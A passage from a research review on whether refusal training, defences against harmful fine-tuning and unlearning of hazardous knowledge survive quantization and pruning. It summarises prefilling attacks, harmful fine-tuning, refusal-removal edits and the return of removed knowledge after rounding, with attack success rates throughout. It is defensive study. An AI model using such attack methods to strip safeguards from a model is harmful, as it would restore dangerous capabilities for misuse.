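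Lyu and colleagues argue that training refusals to hold for more tokens is not quite the right goal. When they inserted a short harmful fragment partway through a refusal, models often went on to write harmful text, even after many tokens of refusing. They therefore train models to recover from the worst of several randomly placed fragments, wherever it falls in the reply. Compression without malicious intent doesn't insert harmful fragments, but the result shows that a refusal can fail after a good start. Some of the replies that Kaya labelled by hand failed similarly, though Kaya had written the first eight tokens of each.

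### Protecting the opening instead

Qi and colleagues' second remedy leaves refusals shallow and guards the early tokens while someone fine-tunes the model on new data. The loss is

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position *t* of a training reply. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. β sets how fast. With β = 2, the weight falls to 0.24 once the token is 2.7 times as probable, and to 0.04 at 7.4 times. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.90 at 7.4 times. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening resists change and the rest of the reply can adapt.

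After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with this one. Uniform weights worked less well. With β = 0.1 at every token, the rate was 86.2%. With β = 2 at every token, it was 0.5%, but a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary loss.

This constraint can't directly harden a model against compression, because it works only if the person changing the model uses it, and rounding the weights involves no training loss. It does suggest that holding the first five tokens steady preserves most of a model's refusals, so a developer might benefit from widening the margins on those tokens.

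Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, take that idea furthest. They train a model to open each reply with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and reward it for the right decision. On attacks spread over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. The explicit decision is useful for compression because a developer can measure its margin directly, but if rounding flips the decision, the reply will probably follow it. The format also comes from a system prompt, which people running the weights themselves may leave out.

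### Deeper training, or just stronger training?

KL divergence doesn't distinguish safer changes from more harmful ones, as Qi and colleagues point out, so a model that had become more harmful later in its replies would also score highly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) instead measures suppression, which is the log-probability the model gave each token of an unsafe reply before safety training minus the log-probability it gives that token afterwards. Suppression is positive when training made the unsafe token less likely.

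Their method, Staged-Competence, uses no recovery examples. It sorts preference pairs by difficulty, according to whether the untrained model's answer is closer to the safe reply or the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages from easy to hard, and each stage uses the model from the previous stage as the DPO reference. DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows beyond the reference model's, so updating the reference makes the gradient strong again.

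They started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their built-in safety training. Averaged over the three, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after Staged-Competence. In other words, the typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely in the first case and about 8,000 times in the second. Prefilling succeeded less often too:

| Model | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
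|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero.

It is less clear that the training shifted suppression toward later tokens. Total suppression over all positions grew about threefold, and suppression at positions 20 to 100 grew 2.7-fold, so the later tokens' share didn't increase. The training seems to have strengthened suppression across all positions. If the margins' sensitivity to the weights grew in the same proportion, the margins would be no more robust to rounding. A model can also make one harmful text extremely unlikely and still write another, which may be why 29.1% of prefilled attacks still succeeded against Llama-3-8B.

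### One chance to refuse, or several

Training refusals to hold beyond the first few words should help them survive compression, because the model can still stop after it begins to comply. If the training affects only the opening words, those words decide the rest of the reply, so compression can remove the refusal by changing a single token.

Take a refusal whose margin is twice the typical shift from 4-bit rounding. Under the noise model, it flips 31% of the time at 2 bits. Now suppose the model also has later points at which it could turn back, each with the same margin as the first. It complies only if it fails at every one. How much this helps depends on whether the failures go together:

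| Chances to refuse | Shifts unrelated | Correlation of 0.5 | Shifts identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 8% | 31% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the outer columns. The model uses the same rounded weights at every position in the reply, so if it also relies on the same refusal direction throughout, a rounding error that weakens that direction at the first token will tend to weaken it at the fortieth.

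The calculation also assumes that later margins are as wide as the first, which recovery training doesn't guarantee. It counts a reply as safe if the model eventually stops, though the first forty tokens of a harmful answer may already contain harmful information. It also leaves out the possibility that a model trained to break off harmful replies might break off harmless ones after compression.

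Methods that rely on sample text, such as GPTQ and Wanda, may also fail to preserve the ability to recover, because ordinary corpora don't contain texts like the recovery examples. The training was also light. Qi and colleagues' settings imply about 160 updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which would move a typical weight by at most about 0.003 and probably by much less, compared with a 4-bit rounding error of about 0.0018.

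### What anyone has measured

No published work appears to have tested whether a model trained this way still refuses after it is quantized or pruned. Researchers have tested such models with prefilling, jailbreaks and further training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), for instance, covers prefilling and fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

Two of Qi and colleagues' results are the most relevant to compression. In the test with many sampling settings, chance rather than an attacker moved the model off its usual first words, much as a rounding error might, and the deepened model complied with harmful requests far less often than the original. But this test left the weights unchanged, so it didn't damage the model's ability to recover. The other test changed the weights by fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, after which the original model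 gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests and the deepened one to 2.1%. However, this kind of fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most for the first few tokens, and nothing suggests that rounding does the same.

Tests that force the start of a quantized model's reply give some evidence about whether it can still refuse later, but only for ordinary models, whose refusals are shallow. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding made Qwen2.5-3B somewhat more likely to continue a reply that began with eight compliant tokens, so compression can weaken a shallow model's already limited ability to recover. The results for Llama-3.2-3B are more encouraging for the argument. The model's 4-bit copy complied with jailbreaks less often than the original when it began its own replies, but when replies to the same prompts were started with "Sure, here is", the difference shrank to 1.3 points and was not significant.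 The same rounding error affected the opening and the continuation differently, so the two don't have to fail together.

Some models' activations also seem to contain information about harm that their replies don't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply, and reports that the activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text far better than those at the model's own words. The paper uses this signal while the model is running, so it isn't hardening, and nobody seems to have checked whether the signal survives 4-bit rounding, either.

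An experiment that needs little compute could settle this question. Researchers would start with a small model whose unhardened low-bit copies clearly lose refusals, and train two versions of it. One would get recovery training. The other would be a control, trained on the same requests and refusals for the same number of updates but with *k* always 0, because the extra refusal training could widen the first-token margin by itself. They would then compress both versions in several formats, including some that use sample text, and also test pruning.

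The test should run each harmful request twice, once with the model beginning its own reply and once with 5, 20 or 40 harmful tokens already written. The main measure is how often a reply that opens compliantly ends up harmful. If depth survives compression, that share should stay low in the recovery-trained copies and high in the controls, even if both versions flip their first tokens equally often. If the two versions differ only in how often they flip the first token, the benefit came from wider margins, not depth. Replies would have to run well past the 128 tokens that Kaya allowed, to give the model room to return to refusing, and the judge would have to record how much harmful content came out before it did. Harmless requests, some with long answers, would show whether the compressed model had started interrupting itself.

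## Do defences against harmful fine-tuning also protect against compression?

Like the tests of deepened refusals, most research on changes to released models uses further training, not compression. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a model's refusals, deliberately or by accident. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against it. Some require control over the fine-tuning or a repair afterwards, which the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on defences that a developer builds in before release. If one of these also protected against compression, the developer could harden a model against both at once.

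### Fine-tuning and rounding as weight changes

Fine-tuning and rounding both change the weights after release, so a model with wide, insensitive refusal margins should withstand either.

Fine-tuning and rounding move the weights in very different directions, though. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They compared the direction this training pushed the weights with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. The cosine similarity was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training. A random rounding error in one layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama-2, which has about 200 million weights, would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00007 with that harmful direction. In the straight-line approximation, harmless fine-tuning could therefore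 weaken refusals as much as a rounding error about 4,000 times as large.

Fine-tuning also adapts to a defence, because the optimizer computes a new gradient after every step. If the defence blocks one route to harmful answers, the next gradient can point to another. Rounding happens once and doesn't respond to what the model does. A defence that lasts only 50 fine-tuning steps is therefore nearly useless against an attacker but might be enough to withstand rounding.

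A defence can also hinder fine-tuning without making refusals more robust. For example, it might make the loss on harmful answers almost flat near the released weights. The tiny gradient there makes fine-tuning start slowly, but 4-bit rounding changes the weights enough to move the model well outside the flat region.

### Vaccine, Booster and their combination

*Vaccine* (2024) trains the model to keep refusing while its embeddings, here the activations that each attention module passes on, shift in the worst direction:

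$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta_l\|\le\rho}\ L_{\text{safe}}(w;\,h_l+\delta_l)$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals, $h_l$ is the embedding in layer *l*, and $\delta_l$ is a shift of length at most ρ. Vaccine applies SAM to activations instead of weights. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, its models had a harmful score up to 9.8% lower than models with ordinary safety training, but the gain shrank as the share of harmful data rose.

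The argument for transfer is fairly direct here, because rounding the weights also shifts the embeddings. If ρ is at least as large as the shift that rounding causes, the model has already trained on shifts at least that large. But a developer would have to measure the shift for each format and set ρ accordingly.

Booster, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, instead simulates a step of harmful training and penalizes the progress it makes:

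$$\min_w\ L_{\text{safe}}(w)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(w)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(w-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\|}\right)\right]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model writes them readily. If the simulated step lowers it from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.4λ. *Antibody* (2026), a later defence of the same kind, calls the bracketed quantity the harmful loss reduction rate.

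For a short step, the bracket is about $\epsilon\|\nabla L_{\text{harm}}\|$, so Booster makes the probability of harmful answers less sensitive to changes in the weights. The refusal margin is $L_{\text{harm}}-L_{\text{safe}}$, measured over whole replies, so Booster should also help against rounding, but only by steadying the first of these two losses. If the two losses are equally sensitive, in unrelated directions, and Booster halves the sensitivity of the harmful one, the typical shift in the margin from rounding falls by about a fifth. That is equivalent to roughly a third of a bit of extra precision.

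The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both methods need careful tuning of the size of the shift or step, and that poor settings can make the defence fail or destabilise training.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, merged the two methods into one update:

$$g=g_{\text{safe}}+\lambda\,(g_{\text{harm}}-\tilde g_{\text{harm}})$$

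Akram and colleagues compute the safety gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ with Vaccine's embedding shift in place and combine it with Booster's term, which is the harmful gradient before the simulated step minus the gradient after it. After an attack on Llama-2-7B, the combination had the lowest score for harmful content from OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315, while Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, 50%. The test used ten prompts and one run per setting, so that 50% is five refusals. Akram and colleagues describe the trade-off as an observed pattern, not a statistically resolved effect. Each update also takes about four times as much computation as ordinary safety training.

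### RepNoise, TAR and LoX

*Representation Noising* (2024), or RepNoise, tries to remove the information that an attacker would need to recover. In simplified form, its loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}}+\alpha\,D\big(z_{\text{harm}},\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)-\beta\,L_{\text{harm}}$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves ordinary behaviour. $D$ measures how far the model's activations on harmful text, $z_{\text{harm}}$, are from Gaussian noise, and the last term raises the loss on harmful answers. If this worked completely, it would also be the best protection against compression, since rounding can't restore information that is no longer in the weights. But RepNoise seems to depend on the model's earlier safety training. On a Llama-2-7B without safety training, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08, but the improvement held up less well under later fine-tuning than in models that already refused.

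*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. At each training step, TAR runs a short simulated fine-tuning attack *a* on a copy of the model and measures how safe the copy still is:

$$\mathbb E_a\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(w))\big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

$L_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, which can be a DPO loss. The original experiments measured how accurately attacked models answered hazardous questions, and the simulated attacks lowered that accuracy by nearly 26 points. Weighting the tamper-resistance loss more heavily made the models more resistant but reduced their general ability.

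The attack *a* in TAR's formula does not have to be fine-tuning. The published method simulates only fine-tuning attacks, but a developer could replace some of them with rounding or pruning. Casper and colleagues observe that defences of this type each train against a narrow class of tampering, and suggest that training against a more varied set might generalize better.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, need no training at all. They take the difference between the weights after and before safety training, $\Delta W$, keep only its *k* strongest directions, and add a further helping of those:

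$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

With *k* = 6 and α = 1.25, the safety update becomes 2.25 times as large in those six directions of each matrix. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on several datasets. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 32% | 9% |
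| Pure Bad (harmful examples) | 63% | 9% |
| Identity Shifting (an attack that gives the model a new persona) | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The gains were less regular elsewhere. On a Llama-2-7B with about a third as much safety data, LoX made the Identity Shifting attack more successful, at 81.3% compared with 69.3%. One Mistral model wrote nonsense at α = 1.25, so they reduced it to 0.5. More ordinary safety training sometimes did as much as LoX. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the Llama-2 with less safety data had an attack success rate of 47%. LoX cut this to 13%, and the larger safety dataset alone cut it to 11%. (On Mistral, the larger dataset raised the rate from 12% to 22%.)

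Perin and colleagues attribute the results to LoX moving the model from a narrow valley to a flat zone. They mapped only two directions, the one in which LoX moves the weights and the average one in which fine-tuning moves them. A rounding error is almost perpendicular to both, so the map doesn't cover it.

Another reason LoX might help against rounding is that it enlarges the safety update along six directions, while the rounding errors stay about the same size. If the refusal margin came entirely from those directions and grew in proportion, without becoming more sensitive to the weights, it would be 2.25 times as wide, enough to offset the loss of slightly more than one bit of precision. This estimate is optimistic, since the margin may well become more sensitive too. Enlarging the safety update could also increase over-refusal, which the main experiments don't measure.

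### How well the defences resist attack now

Later tests have been much harsher than the original ones. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each attack and chose the most harmful one that left the model with at least 90% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. They scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks. TAR lowered the average to 0.79, and Booster stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score.

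Some defences also made the models much less capable. T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that shifts only selected layers, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, about the level of guessing. A TAR model released by its original developers scored about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings for this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The weaker attack is probably more relevant to compression, though it still follows a gradient.

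Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguarded models also fail against simple methods that involve no training. Across three sets of harmful requests, these methods raised attack success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that the safeguards suppress harmful knowledge without removing it.

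They propose Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which simulates one of these methods during training. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights after the simulated attack, the loss is, apart from weighting constants,

$$-\log L_{\text{harm}}(\tilde w)+L_{\text{safe}}(w)$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely in the attacked copy, and the second keeps the original model refusing. On Gemma-3-1B, ART cut the success rate of the simulated method from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from 0%.

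Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also measure whether protection against one kind of weight change carries over to another. The numbers are attack success rates:

| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | After the method without training |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

Fine-tuning and the method ART trains against are both deliberate changes aimed at the model's refusals, so they have more in common with each other than either has with rounding. Even so, TAR, which trains against fine-tuning, gave only some protection against the other method, and ART gave none against fine-tuning.

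### Tests under quantization and pruning

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models defended with Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise, TAR, LoX or ART still refuse after ordinary quantization or pruning. Eight of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* are forms of fine-tuning, and the ninth perturbs embeddings. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) includes RepNoise and TAR, but as ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge rather than to keep it refusing. Casper and colleagues noted the lack of adversarial tests of this kind, but it would be easier to convert a defended model to a common format and check whether it still refuses.

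LoX would be the easiest method to start with, because it takes only a few matrix operations on weights the developer already has. The comparison should include a model given additional ordinary safety training, since that alone worked about as well as LoX in one of the fine-tuning experiments.

### When quantization disturbs the defence

Quantization can also interfere with a defence directly. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) examined tools for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Only one tool, Neural Cleanse, worked at full precision, and it failed on 8-bit copies. The paper's suggested reasons include lost gradients and weaker separation between clean and poisoned examples. These tools inspect a model rather than train it, so the result is weak evidence about refusals. But it shows that a defence can fail at 8 bits, where refusals usually survive.

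*Silent Alarm* (2026) reports an effect in the opposite direction. It measured how well models distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones, before and after quantization. In the models whose weights had been deliberately edited to remove refusals, quantization could partly restore this ability. The paper suggests, but did not test, that rounding partly erases such edits because they are precise.

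If that explanation is right, whether a defence survives rounding depends on how it works. An edit that relies on exact cancellation is fragile, because rounding restores a little of what was cancelled. LoX makes the safety update larger, so rounding disturbs it proportionally less. A defence that relies on finely balanced weights to trap an attacker's optimizer would be closer to the fragile case.

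Rounding can weaken the harmful change in the same way. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) took models fine-tuned on harmful examples and compressed only the difference between the new and original weights, sometimes to one bit per weight. This reduced the damage to safety in most cases, though Mistral-7B still lost its guardrails. The original weights were not rounded, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the whole model is compressed.

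## Does dangerous knowledge that was removed stay removed after quantization?

Almost no one has tested whether a model hardened against harmful fine-tuning still refuses after compression. The most direct tests of hardening against real quantization come from research on unlearning, which means training a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Developers use it on private data, copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Several groups have tried to make the loss permanent before release, then rounded the weights with ordinary quantizers and measured what knowledge returned. These tests don't directly measure refusal, since losing knowledge isn't the same as refusing to share it.

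### How unlearning works

The developer picks a forget set, the text whose influence should go, and a retain set, similar text whose influence should stay. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

where α sets how strongly to protect the retained knowledge. The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards and makes the forget text less probable. Without a retain term it ruins the model.

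Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is DPO with only a rejected reply:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is a forget text and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning. The loss pushes the text's probability down less strongly as the text becomes less probable, which keeps training from diverging as it does with gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the push falls to half strength once the text is about 60,000 times less probable than it was before unlearning.

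### What comes back at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed QuadA, were the first to examine the problem closely, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They used MUSE, a benchmark with two forget sets, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. MUSE measures how closely a model copies the forgotten text when given its opening, and how well it answers questions about that text and about the retained text. They report that, at full precision, models unlearned by methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After plain 4-bit rounding, they kept 83%.

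The table shows the news results. The unlearned rows are averages over four such methods, and the last two rows are remedies described below. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the third.

| Model | Copies forgotten text | Answers on forgotten text | Answers on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 bits | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles, 4 bits | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
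| Unlearned, full precision | 7.8 | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 31.5 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| Unlearned with SURE, 4 bits | 20.2 | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| Unlearned with the landscape method, 4 bits | 22.0 | 31.2 | 35.1 |

After quantization, the unlearned models resemble the quantized original in every column. Quantization brought back the knowledge that unlearning had removed, and it also reversed most of the damage unlearning had done to the knowledge the models were meant to keep.

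The headline percentages depend on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one method on the novels, where retained knowledge rises from 13% to 89% after quantization. The 13% is relative to the full-precision original model, while the 89% is relative to the 4-bit original, which copies less. Relative to the full-precision original, the 89% would be 76%.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying of the news articles rises from about 13% to 54% of the full-precision original model's score after 4-bit quantization. The paper's baseline scores match the earlier ones digit for digit, and the rise appears milder because every score is divided by the full-precision original's. Dividing the 4-bit scores by the 4-bit original's gives about 92%.

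At 8 bits, the unlearned models behaved almost as they did at full precision. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ brought back about as much of the removed knowledge as plain rounding did.

### Is the update simply rounded away?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of removed knowledge to how little unlearning changes the weights, since it uses small learning rates and a retain term. Suppose the rounding step is 0.02 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.051 to 0.053. Both values round to 0.06, so quantization erases the change. At 8 bits the steps are much finer, so the two values stay distinct and the change survives.

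This is right for one weight but misleading for billions. Suppose many weights are spread evenly over a grid with steps of 0.02, and unlearning moves each one up by 0.002. Nine in ten round to the same value as before. The tenth crosses a boundary and jumps a full step, as when a weight moves from 0.049 to 0.051 and its rounded value goes from 0.04 to 0.06. The average change after rounding is one tenth of 0.02, or 0.002, the same as before rounding. Rounding adds noise, but over 10,000 equally important weights the intended total change is 20 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.6.

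Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured weight updates 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest 4-bit step, which they put at 0.00084. They conclude that rounding erases these updates. But even the smallest updates should push roughly 10 million of Llama-3.1-8B's 8 billion weights across a rounding boundary. The same reasoning would also rule out forgetting at 16 bits. Yet the uncompressed models had forgotten when tested in bfloat16, where neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, at least six times the largest of these updates.

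A further objection comes from the original MUSE models, which were fine-tuned on the articles and novels for five epochs (passes over the data) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues later used to remove that text. If rounding wiped out changes of this size, it should have wiped out the memorization too. But the 4-bit original still scores 85.3 for copying the novels, against 13.6 for a model never trained on them. The fine-tuning may have moved the weights further in total, since it covered more text, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

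Rounding also does little to move the model back toward the weights it had before unlearning. If unlearning moves each of 8 billion weights by 10⁻⁵, a random 4-bit error typically covers only about 0.2% of the distance back, because almost all of the error points in other directions.

The remaining explanation is that forgetting depends on the other weights staying close to their original values. Rounding moves a typical weight 100 times further than unlearning did, and a small correction that suits the original weights may not suit the rounded ones. Wang and colleagues plotted the losses around an unlearned model in two random directions and found that the forget loss curved much more sharply than the retain loss. This illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it, because the plot covers only one model and two directions.

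Kaya's controls would help test whether the knowledge returns mainly because unlearning updates are small. Researchers could add Gaussian noise with the same norm as the rounding error to an unlearned model, and separately add the unlearning update at full precision to the rounded original model. Small updates are probably the main cause if the update still works on top of the rounded weights, but not if the noise alone brings the knowledge back.

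### Hazardous knowledge comes back less

WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, is a closer stand-in for dangerous knowledge than news articles and novels. Sadhu and colleagues applied two unlearning methods, NPO and their own MANSU, to each subject in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rounded the models' weights to 4 bits. Random guessing would score about 25% on the test.

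| Subject | Original | NPO, 16 bits → 4 bits | MANSU, 16 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 76.3% | 44.3% → 42.3% | 43.0% → 39.0% |
| Chemistry | 53.3% | 25.3% → 22.7% | 33.3% → 30.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 47.7% | 34.0% → 34.3% | 32.3% → 31.3% |

NPO is one of the methods whose updates quantization supposedly rounds away, yet its forgetting survived almost completely. Quantization restored 5 of the 50 points that gradient ascent had removed on biology. The paper's text describes gaps of 6 to 7 points for every gradient-based method, but its results for this model don't show them.

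Quantization can bring back removed knowledge on these tests. A variant of NPO lowered Qwen-3-8B's cybersecurity accuracy by 26.7 points, but the model recovered half of those points at 4 bits. Where the knowledge seems to stay removed, it is hard to say how much of the effect is just the 4-bit model answering questions less well, because the comparison leaves out the original model at 4 bits.

Two other tests suggest that large recoveries are not the rule. *RepSelect* (2026) measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to correct WMDP biology answers. After the paper's own unlearning method, rounding to 4 or 8 bits raised this probability by at most 0.1 points. For every method tested, fine-tuning on related text recovered at least as much as rounding. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) examined 150 unlearned models at 4 bits. In many of them, some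 scores fell, including one for how easily a model can be made to recite the text.

The difference between the MUSE and WMDP results may come from the kind of knowledge each one tests. Models learned the WMDP knowledge from many scattered texts during pretraining, whereas the MUSE models had recently memorized particular passages. The tests also differ in format, and WMDP's multiple-choice score can miss knowledge that would show up in free text.

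### Larger changes in fewer places

Larger updates are the obvious remedy if small ones are the problem. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold, to 10⁻⁴, and updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set, usually the top 1% to 10%.

SURE stopped most of the copying. With NPO and a retain term on the novels, the 4-bit copying score fell from 70.9 to 16.1. But SURE did not remove knowledge of what happens in the novels, since the 4-bit model scored 36.9 on questions about them, compared with 36.8 for the 4-bit original. The score on retained knowledge dropped from 50.4 to 34.9, and combining SURE with one version of gradient ascent reduced general factual recall to zero. Without the restriction to a few parts of the model, two of the four methods erased all the retained knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also warn that SURE is very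 sensitive to its settings.

MANSU picks out the feed-forward layers that matter most for the answers to be forgotten, limits damage to retained knowledge, and then enlarges any update smaller than a 4-bit quantization step. An appendix instead describes resetting the small updates to zero, so it's unclear which version produced the results. MANSU preserved general knowledge slightly better than NPO, but NPO removed more chemistry knowledge. The enlargement step mattered less than the argument for it suggests, since without it biology accuracy still fell by 0.8 points after 4-bit quantization instead of rebounding.

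In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the model and train only small added matrices. This concentrates the change so that the combined update is large enough to survive 4-bit quantization.

### Flatter solutions and simpler optimizers

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a model to tolerate small changes to its weights, so it should help if sharpness is the problem. Fan and colleagues (2025) applied it to unlearning, mainly to keep fine-tuning from restoring the removed knowledge. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included SAM in a study of how the choice of optimizer affects unlearning under 4-bit GPTQ.

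They compared optimizers that use different amounts of information and found that forgetting survived quantization better with those that use less. It was least durable with Sophia, which estimates curvature, more durable with Adam, and more durable still with a 1-bit Adam that keeps only the sign of each update, although all three had produced about the same amount of forgetting before quantization. A zeroth-order optimizer, which works from loss values alone and so smooths the loss, produced less forgetting at first and did the most damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep, but its 4-bit models retained the least of the knowledge targeted for removal.

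Their best method alternates 20 steps of Adam with 20 zeroth-order steps, ending with the zeroth-order steps. On the novels, it beat Adam, 1-bit Adam and SAM after quantization. Giving Adam more of the steps made the forgetting less durable. They also blended the weights of pairs of unlearned models. Blends of the Adam and sign-based models kept the same scores throughout, but blends of the Adam and zeroth-order models did not, which suggests that the zeroth-order optimizer finds a different kind of solution.

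Their explanation for the sign-based optimizers is less convincing. They argue that compressing the updates teaches the model to tolerate rounded weights, but rounding an update doesn't expose the model to rounded weights. Sign-based steps may simply move more weights further. Lang and colleagues used WMDP only to test robustness to further fine-tuning, so their quantization results don't cover dangerous knowledge.

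Wang and colleagues attack the sharpness more directly:

1. For each weight, estimate how sharply the forget loss and the retain loss curve, using the average squared gradient, and divide the first by the second.
2. Take the 0.1% of weights with the highest ratio and find the rows of the weight matrices that contain them.
3. While computing the forget loss, round those rows as the expected quantizer would.
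4. Update only the layers whose gradients are large for the forget loss and small for the retain loss.

In the last two rows of the news table, the landscape method keeps somewhat more of the retained knowledge than SURE and answers fewer questions about the forgotten articles, but it copies slightly more text. Both methods preserve the full-precision result, including the damage to retained knowledge. They score 32 to 35 on retained articles, compared with 46.5 for the model retrained without the forgotten articles.

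Step 3 imitates a known quantizer, so a harder test is whether hardening also works with others. With one version of gradient ascent, the copying score was 33 to 34 without hardening. With hardening, it was 22.2 under the quantizer from the main experiments, 23.5 under GPTQ and 26.0 under AWQ. Most of the benefit carried over to GPTQ, and somewhat less to AWQ.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports little recovery with a more recent method. After 4-bit quantization, the copying score rose by 4.7 to 5.8 on the news articles and did not rise on the novels, where it was 0.9. The score for answers about the news articles rose more, by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 36.0.

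### A recovery that depends on how the model is deployed

Khan and Sohel (2026) report recovery in a different setup in *DurableUn*. They froze Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights at 4 bits and trained an adapter, a small set of extra matrices applied on top of those weights. They tried to make the model forget facts about invented authors. After gradient ascent, it got 2.8% of them right, but this rose to 26.2% after simulated 4-bit rounding.

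The effect vanished when they merged the adapter into the weights and used a real 4-bit quantizer. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 7.0% to 1.4%, though real 8-bit rounding raised it to 11.0%. Developers often merge adapters before release, so the 26.2% figure applies to one way of deploying a model and is weak evidence about the files that most converters produce.

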